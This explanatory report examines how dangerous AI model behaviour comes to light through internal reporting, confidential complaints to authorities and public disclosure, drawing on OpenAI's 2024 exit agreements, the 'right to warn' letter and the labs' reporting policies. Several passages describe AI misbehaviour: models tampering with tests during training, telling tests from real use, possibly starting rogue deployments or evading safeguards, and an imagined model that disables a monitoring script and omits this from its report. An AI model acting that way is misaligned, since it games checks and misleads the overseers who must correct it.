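# Internal reporting and public disclosure in AI laboratories and state agencies, and how each brings dangerous model behaviour to light

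## Who sees dangerous model behaviour first, and whom they can tell

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, and state agencies that use or supervise it, rely largely on their own staff to notice when a model does something dangerous. An employee who notices can report it inside the organisation, report it confidentially to a public authority, or make it public. People who pass on such information are commonly called whistleblowers. Laws, company policies and employment contracts treat these options very differently. The choice affects the employee's job, the secrecy of the technology, and whether anyone who can intervene learns of the danger in time.

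Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, able to write, program and reason across many fields. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called laboratories. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task of many steps with little supervision. Many frontier models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and they use the term monitorability for how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading it. Dangerous model behaviour includes things a model has done, such as entering a computer without authorisation or deceiving its developers, and things tests show it could do, such as helping an amateur make a weapon.

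### Where the behaviour first shows

During training, a model makes a vast number of attempts at tasks, and the training software reinforces the successful ones. Engineers who read these attempts sometimes find that the model has cheated, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does nothing useful, or by tampering with the tests themselves. Staff also test the model internally, sometimes by giving it an apparently unwatched chance to act against the company and recording what it does. Employees then use the model on the company's own code and research, which produces logs of that use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that laboratories report any unauthorised action or unexplained anomaly during internal use. It recommends a deliberately low threshold, to catch warning signs before anyone has confirmed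 what they mean.

Staff can use a model for weeks or months before the public sees it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues note that outsiders often do not know how long this period lasted for other recent models.

Logs of internal use matter because they can show failures that tests miss. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected in pre-release testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff saw failures during limited internal use that existing tests had not captured, and how the company paused access to the model.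 A model's chain of thought helps people who read such logs, but only while it remains an accurate record of the model's reasoning. If training penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write something more presentable without changing its behaviour. Delaney and colleagues count at least two occasions on which Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought. An outsider who has only the finished model can hardly detect such an error.

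Apart from what insiders report, outsiders have little information about a model that a company uses only internally. A product on the market draws user complaints, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, whether or not the company wants them. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model in internal use produces none of these signals, although it may run with fewer safeguards than the public version and with access to the company's own systems. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. They add that regulators can face a circular problem, because they must know that a system exists and falls under the law before they can demand information about it, and only the company knows that.

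Third-party evaluators, organisations that a laboratory allows to test its models or examine its records, can see some of what employees see. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran a pilot exercise from February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evaluators' conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. No outsider could have reached that judgement from published material. But the four companies took part by choice, and employees remain the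 main witnesses to whatever happens between such exercises.

### Three routes out of the room

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical employee who works on a routine internal test of a new model. The test reveals that the model, with some coaxing past its safeguards, will plan and execute cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The employee also knows that the company, under pressure from competitors, has added safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, has otherwise ignored the danger, and has misstated the test results in public.

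That person can use an internal channel: a manager, a hotline, a safety officer or the board. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers staff such a channel "with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or any other harm an employer imposes on someone for reporting a concern. An internal report breaches no confidence and can include all the evidence. But it depends on someone higher up wanting to hear it, and in the invented case the people higher up have already made their decision.

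A report to an authority goes in confidence to a regulator, an attorney general, a legislature or an inspector general (an official who investigates a government agency from within). If a statute forbids employers to punish the person who reports, the report is a protected disclosure, and an employee who is punished for it can sue or complain to an agency. These statutes vary in scope. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of some law or regulation. A company may release a dangerous model without violating any, so an employee who reports the release may not be protected. Private companies build most of the models, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private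 ones.

Contracts can block this route even where a statute allows it. Non-disclosure agreements forbid employees to share confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but employees cannot know in advance whether a court will do so, and LawAI regards this uncertainty as a deterrent. A report may also reveal trade secrets. Since 2016 federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, provided they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity, too, does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

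Public disclosure means making information available to everyone, by name or anonymously, directly or through the press. It has the least legal protection. Even the federal bill that Bullock and Arnold favour would protect reports to officials or within the company, but probably not disclosures to the media. Someone who goes public therefore depends on journalists to protect their source, and on colleagues to confirm the account or at least not turn against the person who gave it.

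*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives a rough picture of how whistleblowers fare, based on 30 cases from various industries between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67% of the cases (the range reflects missing information). At least 43% of the whistleblowers had to overcome a fear of retaliation, at least 47% the prospect of losing standing among the people around them, and at least 40% doubt that anyone would act. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who kept quiet. It also comes from lists of famous whistleblowers, most of whom succeeded, so it probably understates how many people stay anonymous.

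Anonymity also protects people less than it may appear to. A hotline can remove a name, but if only five people ran the test, readers can tell from the report's content that it came from one of them. Beri and Baker mention a reason to report openly instead, which is that retaliation is easier to recognise when everyone knows who made the report.

### Five steps from event to action

Whichever route the information takes, five things have to happen before it does any good. Someone must notice the behaviour. Someone must report it. The report must reach an oversight body, meaning a body outside the management line that can demand information or order action, such as a regulator or a legislative committee. The body must be able to verify the report. And it must act. If each chance supposes that the steps before it have succeeded, the chance of success is their product:

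P(action) = P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(reaches the body) × P(verified) × P(body acts)

The table works through the first four steps. All the input numbers are invented, and they come from no study.

| Route (invented numbers) | Noticed | Reported | Reaches the body | Verified | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | about 9% |
| Public disclosure | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.4 | about 2% |
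| Internal channel, with more forwarding | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | about 30% |

The inputs reflect three differences between internal reports and press disclosures. Most people would rather speak to a manager than to a newspaper, so the inputs are 0.6 for the manager and 0.05 for the newspaper. Management passes few internal reports to anyone outside, while a regulator will almost certainly read a newspaper story. An internal report that does get out includes its logs, but a press account may rest on one unnamed person's memory.

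Because the chances multiply, improving the least likely step can raise the overall chance the most. On the internal route, that step is forwarding. If staff noticed every dangerous event, the overall chance would rise only from 9% to about 10%. Perfect verification would raise it to 11%, and a report from every employee who noticed something would raise it to 14%. If managers forwarded every report, it would rise to 43%. A laboratory would therefore gain more by ensuring that managers forward reports than by concentrating on awareness training and a friendlier hotline.

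Public disclosure is limited mainly by how few people are willing to do it. The chance of a report would have to rise from 0.05 to about 0.25 for this route to match the internal channel's original 9%. A confidential report to an authority, which has no row in the table, skips the forwarding step, but fewer people dare to make one.

The last step, whether a body acts on a verified report, could change the ranking. If the body is equally likely to act whatever the report's origin, the order in the table stands. But publicity may force it to act. With these numbers, the two routes would be equally effective if the body were about five times as likely to act on a public disclosure as on an internal report. That is a large difference, though not an absurd one for an agency that would rather not act.

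This probability model ignores timing, so a report that arrives a year late counts as a success. It also ignores the harm done by false alarms and the number of people who know. Suppose ten employees saw the test results and each independently had a 0.05 chance of going public. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which would raise the public route's chance of success from 2% to about 14%. Real colleagues don't decide independently, because they share managers and contracts, and the dismissal of one frightens the others.

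The most serious omission is that the routes influence each other. In the cases that Beri and Baker studied, half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outside party. An external report thus often follows an internal one that was buried. The possibility of external reporting also affects internal reporting, because a manager who knows that staff can go to a regulator or a reporter has a reason to forward a report that would otherwise be held back. But a leak may lead management to restrict who can read the logs, and then fewer people notice dangerous behaviour. The 2% in the table is therefore not a reason to dismiss public disclosure, since the possibility of it may help keep the internal figure from being even lower.

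### What secrecy and publicity cost

A company can suppress an internal report. Even if it doesn't, competitors can't learn from a report that stays inside the company, and may repeat the same mistake. Delaney and colleagues stress that serious misbehaviour in one laboratory's model is evidence about the models of every other laboratory. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

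Reporting to an authority protects confidential information but sacrifices some speed and certainty. The authority needs enough staff to read the reports. Beri and Baker cite the United States Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. It received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics estimate that 30 to 50 staff sift them. The authority also needs a way to check what it is told. New state laws in California and New York require large developers to send regulators summaries of their internal risk assessments, but Kwon and Casper object that neither law gives the regulator an independent way to find out whether a summary is accurate. An employee's report may be the only thing an official can check the summary against.

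Publicity can also do damage. A detailed account of what a model can do, and how someone got it to do so, may help others to copy it. LawAI adds that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring one employee who had access to them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) takes seriously the worry that news of a laboratory shifting much of its computing power to internal research might push competitors to do the same. It also considers the possibility that a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developers' intentions, could use published details of the safeguards to evade them. Public claims are also hard to check, because the company can deny them without opening its logs and readers have no way to tell a careful witness from a disgruntled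 one.

As a remedy, Charnock and colleagues propose giving summaries to the public and sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. This works for planned reporting by a company that cooperates. For the harder case, where someone has found a danger and the company may not want to know, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sketches an escalation path for outside evaluators who work within a laboratory. A serious concern goes to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if it is grave or nobody resolves it, and in exceptional cases to government. Managers who might prefer to skip the forwarding step in the table would therefore no longer control it. The paper acknowledges that the outer stages of this path may be difficult to establish while such assessments remain voluntary. It also calls for exceptions to confidentiality in the evaluators'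 agreements, because without them evaluators could not take a concern very far.

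## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 open letter

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI was still asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and warning them that their shares could depend on it. Within two months of the press learning this, current and former employees had published an open letter and filed a complaint with a federal agency. The publicity led OpenAI to change the contracts within days, but it revealed much less about the company's models.

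### How the exit papers worked

At OpenAI, as at many start-ups, equity makes up most of what staff expect to earn. It vests over time, and employees assume that vested shares belong to them, just as last year's salary does.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, broke the story on 17 May 2024. In a passage that Willison quotes, she describes an agreement that barred former employees for life from criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

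Five days later Vox (2024) published the documents. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims, which waives the right to sue, or lose their vested equity. The company was therefore offering people equity they already had in exchange for their silence. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. Two employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, one for a week and the other for two. Company representatives pushed back and reminded one of them that refusing to sign could affect their equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

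One former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets shareholders sell. OpenAI shares are not traded on a stock exchange, so someone excluded from every tender offer may never be able to sell. The incorporation documents of the company that holds the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell and let it reduce any terminated employee's vested holding to zero.

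Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* (2024) that he had urged chief executive Sam Altman the year before to "pivot to safety" by putting more resources into safeguards and pushing less hard to ship new models. Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree, but very little changed. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that June that Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose it. OpenAI later said it would not take vested equity from people who hadn't signed, but he could not have known that when he refused. Refusing left him free to criticise the company in public, which most of those who had left before him could not do.

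### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman apologised the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. The documents that Vox obtained make both statements harder to accept. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day threat, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Altman may have signed without reading closely, so his signature alone does not prove what he knew. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

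The apology also covered less than it appeared to. A company that bars someone from every tender offer has, strictly speaking, clawed nothing back.

By 22 May OpenAI had gone further, saying it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual. It said only that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Piper noted that this was not a commitment. If Kwon's dates are right, executives left the language unchanged for about a month after learning of the problem, then changed it within five days of reading about it in the press.

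Outsiders had trouble checking whether the releases took place. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on a discussion forum, estimates that the terms had silenced hundreds of former employees. It notes that OpenAI emailed releases to some of them, but few had publicly confirmed receiving one. A former employee who said nothing might have been free but uninterested in commenting, or might still have been bound and unable to say so. The post's title refers to the warrant canary, a statement by a company that it has never received a secret warrant. If the company receives one and is barred from revealing it, it can delete the statement. Similarly, when some former employees say publicly that they are free to criticise OpenAI, readers can infer that those who don't may still be bound, though this inference is much weaker.

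### The "right to warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven were former OpenAI employees and four were current ones. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously, even though OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier not to enforce its ban on criticism.

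The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
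3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise these concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding because it would cover disclosures that breach a valid confidentiality agreement. The signatories qualified it by accepting that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that concerns should first go through an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public. A company could therefore considerably limit public disclosure by building a process that its staff trust. But the letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employee and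 employer in a dispute are unlikely to agree on either.

The signatories made their requests because ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold illustrate this gap with Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. For some time nobody could say with confidence whether it was illegal. After the courts had decided, new services with slightly different technology won their first cases, until the Supreme Court reversed the relevant decision in 2005. An employee who had to name a broken law before speaking would have had to wait years. Bullock and Arnold also show that the signatories' idea has precedents in American law, which already protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public and railway workers who report hazardous conditions, whether or not anyone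 has broken a rule.

The companies worry about losing trade secrets. The letter's proviso on trade secrets addresses that worry only when an employee can describe the danger without explaining how the system works.

Critics also said the letter lacked detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their alarm to particular products and decisions. Platformer found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, about a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine. It attributed the lack of detail to agreements with their employers that forbade the signatories to say more.

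That explanation fits the letter quite well, because OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism but kept its confidentiality obligations. After May 2024, a former employee could call the company reckless but could not publish a test result that led them to think so.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate was crucial. It also created an anonymous hotline for staff, which later became part of a written reporting policy.

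### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Employees could not easily report a dangerous model as a breach of law, but they could more easily report their contracts as one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has rules against agreements that discourage people from bringing concerns to regulators. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that representatives of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC, in a letter of 1 July 2024, to enforce these rules against OpenAI. The letter referred to a formal complaint that the whistleblowers had already filed.

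WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reports that the whistleblowers alleged OpenAI's agreements required employees to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, with no exemption for reporting securities violations. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion in awards since 2012, and an employee who has waived any share of that money has less reason to risk a career by reporting. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that the whistleblowers wanted the commission to approve an investigation immediately and to review the company's current efforts.

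The letter was a confidential report to an authority, but it had leaked by 13 July, less than two weeks after it was sent. That day, the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2024) called the contracts illegal in a press release about the letter. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) also obtained a copy and wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators".

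No penalty or order against OpenAI over these agreements had become public by mid-2025. The SEC generally does not comment on investigations, so this does not show that it ignored the complaint. Bullock and Arnold noted that summer that OpenAI's promise had not changed the law, so other laboratories were still free to propose equally broad terms. Even a swift ruling would have dealt only with the wording of contracts, because the complaint gave the SEC no reason to examine a model.

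### A security memo and a dismissal

In April 2024, a month before the exit papers became public, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* (2024), citing The Information, reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

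He gave his side in June, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that after a security incident he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against foreign states stealing its key secrets were badly inadequate, and had shared it with board members. He said the personnel department gave him a warning over the memo, and that when OpenAI dismissed him some months later, it told him the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again. According to him, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material.

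OpenAI told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

The two sides agree that he raised security concerns inside the company but disagree about why he lost his job. Neither the memo nor the findings of the investigation are public, so an outsider cannot settle it. Sharing a draft with outside colleagues may well have broken company rules. The company could have enforced those rules for reasons unrelated to the memo, or used them as a pretext to remove a critic. His colleagues could conclude that writing to the board was risky without knowing which explanation was true. The memo went through the internal channel all the way to the directors, and it concerned the theft of models more than their behaviour. The public learned of it only because he had been dismissed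 and was willing to talk.

### The test in India

Kokotajlo's one specific complaint concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed advanced models before release. OpenAI ran the board with Microsoft, its largest investor, which used OpenAI's models in its own products. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had applied them to several models, "including GPT-4". In The New York Times of 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the test had used GPT-4.

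Part of the story had been public for more than a year. In February 2023 Roose published a conversation in which the Bing chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and said it wanted to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months earlier. A Microsoft manager had claimed that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no complaints, but later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". That statement may be accurate for 2020 without identifying which model was running in 2022.

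In this case, people outside the company may well have been among the first to see the strange behaviour. But only insiders knew which model those people were talking to and whether anyone had approved it, and that knowledge was what made the behaviour significant.

Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, states that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. It adds that in the same period he told them the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

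In April 2026, The New Yorker returned to the Indian test of GPT-4 in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the summary in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher and a signatory of the 2024 letter, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

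According to the same summary, Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had advised against it. If the summary is right, Altman could not have withheld the test from his board, because he did not know about it.

Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, so the employees were right about the model and the company's spokesman was wrong. According to Madhyamam, the confirmation came after the New Yorker article, which would mean that the denial stood for almost two years. That date rests on a single second-hand summary, and the confirmation may have come earlier.

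Information about the test also spread slowly inside OpenAI. A director who learns of a skipped safety review from a chance conversation can do little about it, and by June 2024 GPT-4 had been on the market for over a year. McCauley later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports. Musk owns a competing laboratory and had reason to call witnesses who would embarrass Altman, but these witnesses, unlike people who talk to a newspaper, spoke under threat of perjury.

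### Contracts and models compared

Publicity changed OpenAI's contracts faster than either of the other routes did. The company dropped the clause within five days, after keeping it for five years. The affair also helped persuade lawmakers that employees needed statutory protection, which led to a federal bill and contributed to the debate over California's rules. But the change was limited, because OpenAI acted voluntarily, kept confidentiality obligations in place and made no firm commitment on tender offers.

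The public learned only a procedural fact about the models, that one company had probably skipped one review. None of the 2024 disclosures included a test result, a log or a description of what an unreleased model had done. Roose's evening-long conversation with the Bing chatbot had already shown readers more about how a model behaved than these disclosures did.

Part of the difference lies in the evidence. Piper had hundreds of pages with executives' signatures on them, which OpenAI could apologise for but not deny. Kokotajlo had what he and his colleagues remembered and believed, which Microsoft could easily deny. An exit contract is addressed to the employee who copies it, but copying a safety board's minutes or a model's logs would breach the confidentiality agreement that OpenAI kept in force. The remedies differed too. A company can easily delete a clause, but by the time anyone outside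 heard about the Indian test, it was too late to stop it.

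## The internal reporting policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories

In October 2024, five months after the press exposed its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier laboratory to publish its internal reporting policy. The company replaced that three-page policy with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, found no public policy at the other seven as of 3 June 2026.

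### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

In the first version of its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2024) told employees to "feel free to raise issues of concern without fear of reprisal". The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees of AI companies, reviewed that version with outside lawyers and scholars. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the legal team, whose first duty is to protect the company, controlled the process, and OpenAI did not promise to tell people what became of their reports.

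The version that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January gives the coordinating role to a compliance team and separates "AI Safety Concerns" from misconduct. AIWI counts eight of its thirteen recommendations as at least partly met. AIWI was not solely responsible for the changes, since OpenAI told it that a revision was under way before the recommendations arrived.

The table compares the policies. The entries for Anthropic and for the first version of OpenAI's policy are based on the assessments by AIWI and the Future of Life Institute. Where the table lists "None found", the company may still do more in practice than it has written down.

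| | OpenAI 2024 | OpenAI 2026, misconduct | OpenAI 2026, AI safety concerns | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, contractors | Employees, interns, contractors; in the EU also former staff and others | Same | Employees, directors, apparently research partners |
| What counts | Suspected breaches of law or the staff handbook | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policy | Any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
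| Who handles it | Mainly the legal team | An investigation team | Compliance, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Anonymous? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through an outside provider |
| Deadlines | None | Receipt in 2 business days (a target), update in 30 days | None | None found |
| Appeal | None found | None | None | None found |
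| Does the board see it? | No evidence of oversight | Audit committee, if serious enough | Safety committee, "as appropriate" | No separate board route found for reports about executives |
| Authorities | Names federal agencies | Staff may go to any authority without notice | Same | Explains outside routes |
| Press | None found | Leaks are misconduct; narrow exceptions in the EU | Same | No protection found |

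Outside the European Union, OpenAI's internal reporting policy does not cover former employees, who made up most of the signatories of the 2024 open letter.

OpenAI bans retaliation and defines it broadly to include isolating someone or singling them out. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who wanted to punish an employee for reporting would probably describe the punishment in those terms. AIWI also doubts that staff could enforce the ban where the law does not already protect them, because most American technology workers have contracts that let the employer dismiss them at will.

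Anthropic's published reporting channel lets employees report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover everything else. If Anthropic drops a commitment from the Responsible Scaling Policy, employees can no longer report a breach of it. The Future of Life Institute criticises the company for retreating from its pause commitments in version 3.0.

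### One imagined report at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI reads a test log and finds that an unreleased model switched off a monitoring script, finished its task, and wrote a summary that didn't mention switching off the script. This is an AI safety concern under the 2026 policy, since OpenAI lists "unsafe AI model behavior" among its examples.

OpenAI prefers that staff raise such concerns in ordinary working discussions because it thinks judging them takes a lot of context. The engineer therefore tells the team lead. OpenAI expects managers to escalate issues promptly but sets no deadline for a safety concern. If the lead says the script was faulty anyway and the engineer doesn't pursue it, the report goes no further, and Compliance may never have a record of it.

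The engineer can also go to Compliance at any time, or use the Integrity Line, a reporting system that Compliance manages. OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and that it can ask follow-up questions through the system. Anonymity protects the engineer less if they have already raised the same complaint with their team lead.

Compliance then reviews the report with "relevant subject matter experts". OpenAI does not require these experts to come from outside the company, or even from outside the team that trained the model. The review's stated goal is to determine whether the right people are making the decision with sufficient information. If the executive in charge of the launch has seen the log and wants to go ahead, Compliance can conclude that this is a business decision involving the appropriate people, and the report goes no further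 even if the engineer is right about the model.

Compliance may instead pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The advisory group is internal, and the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leadership can override it. Only the board committee is outside management, and the policy lets others judge when it is appropriate to send a report there. So the team lead, Compliance, senior leadership or the advisory group could end the matter before anyone independent of management hears of it. AIWI found no way for the engineer to appeal or to take the report straight to the committee. OpenAI promises to tell the engineer when the review is over but gives no date, and it says the process is not "a formal investigation".

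If a colleague had deleted those lines from the log to hide a failed test, that would be misconduct. OpenAI would aim to acknowledge the report within two business days, check for conflicts of interest, assign an investigator to collect documents and interview people, and normally give an update within 30 days. The procedure is thus much firmer if a person removed the lines. An engineer who knows the policy well might therefore look for a human breach to report, such as someone deliberately skipping a required test.

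The engineer may also go to a public authority at any stage without telling OpenAI. The policy mentions Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general's hotline, which OpenAI says takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. But it classes media leaks as misconduct. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure to act on an earlier report. An engineer in Dublin might therefore have a defence that a colleague in San Francisco lacks.

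At Anthropic, the engineer would first have to work out whether the hidden step breaches the Responsible Scaling Policy. It might not, if the company had run every test it promised to run. A report that qualifies goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan in December 2025. He is part of the company's management, and so is the president, who receives reports about him. Anthropic's text is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because it commits the company to checking its own compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews.

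### Policies that outsiders cannot read

Outsiders know about the reporting policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI largely from the companies' answers to questionnaires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) prints answers from several companies. Google replied that its policy was public, pointed to its code of conduct, and said that "several internal policies" also covered the subject. It said that these covered breaches of its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or evaluators, and that staff could report anonymously. xAI described a much more limited policy, which covered only violations of law and protected outside reports only if they went to a competent regulator. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity.

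Meta has published its harassment policy, but its code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot access. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was writing a separate protocol for AI. Employees would be able to report breaches of Meta's safety framework and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, anonymously if they wished. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, and Meta named no recipient outside management.

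Even less information is available about the others. Alibaba's code of ethics directs employees to a compliance officer. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel for users. Z.ai did not answer the questions, and the institute found nothing public from DeepSeek.

The Future of Life Institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good policy, and gives a zero wherever it has no information. In July 2026 Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google's unpublished policy therefore ranks above a published one of thirteen pages, and I would not take that ranking at face value.

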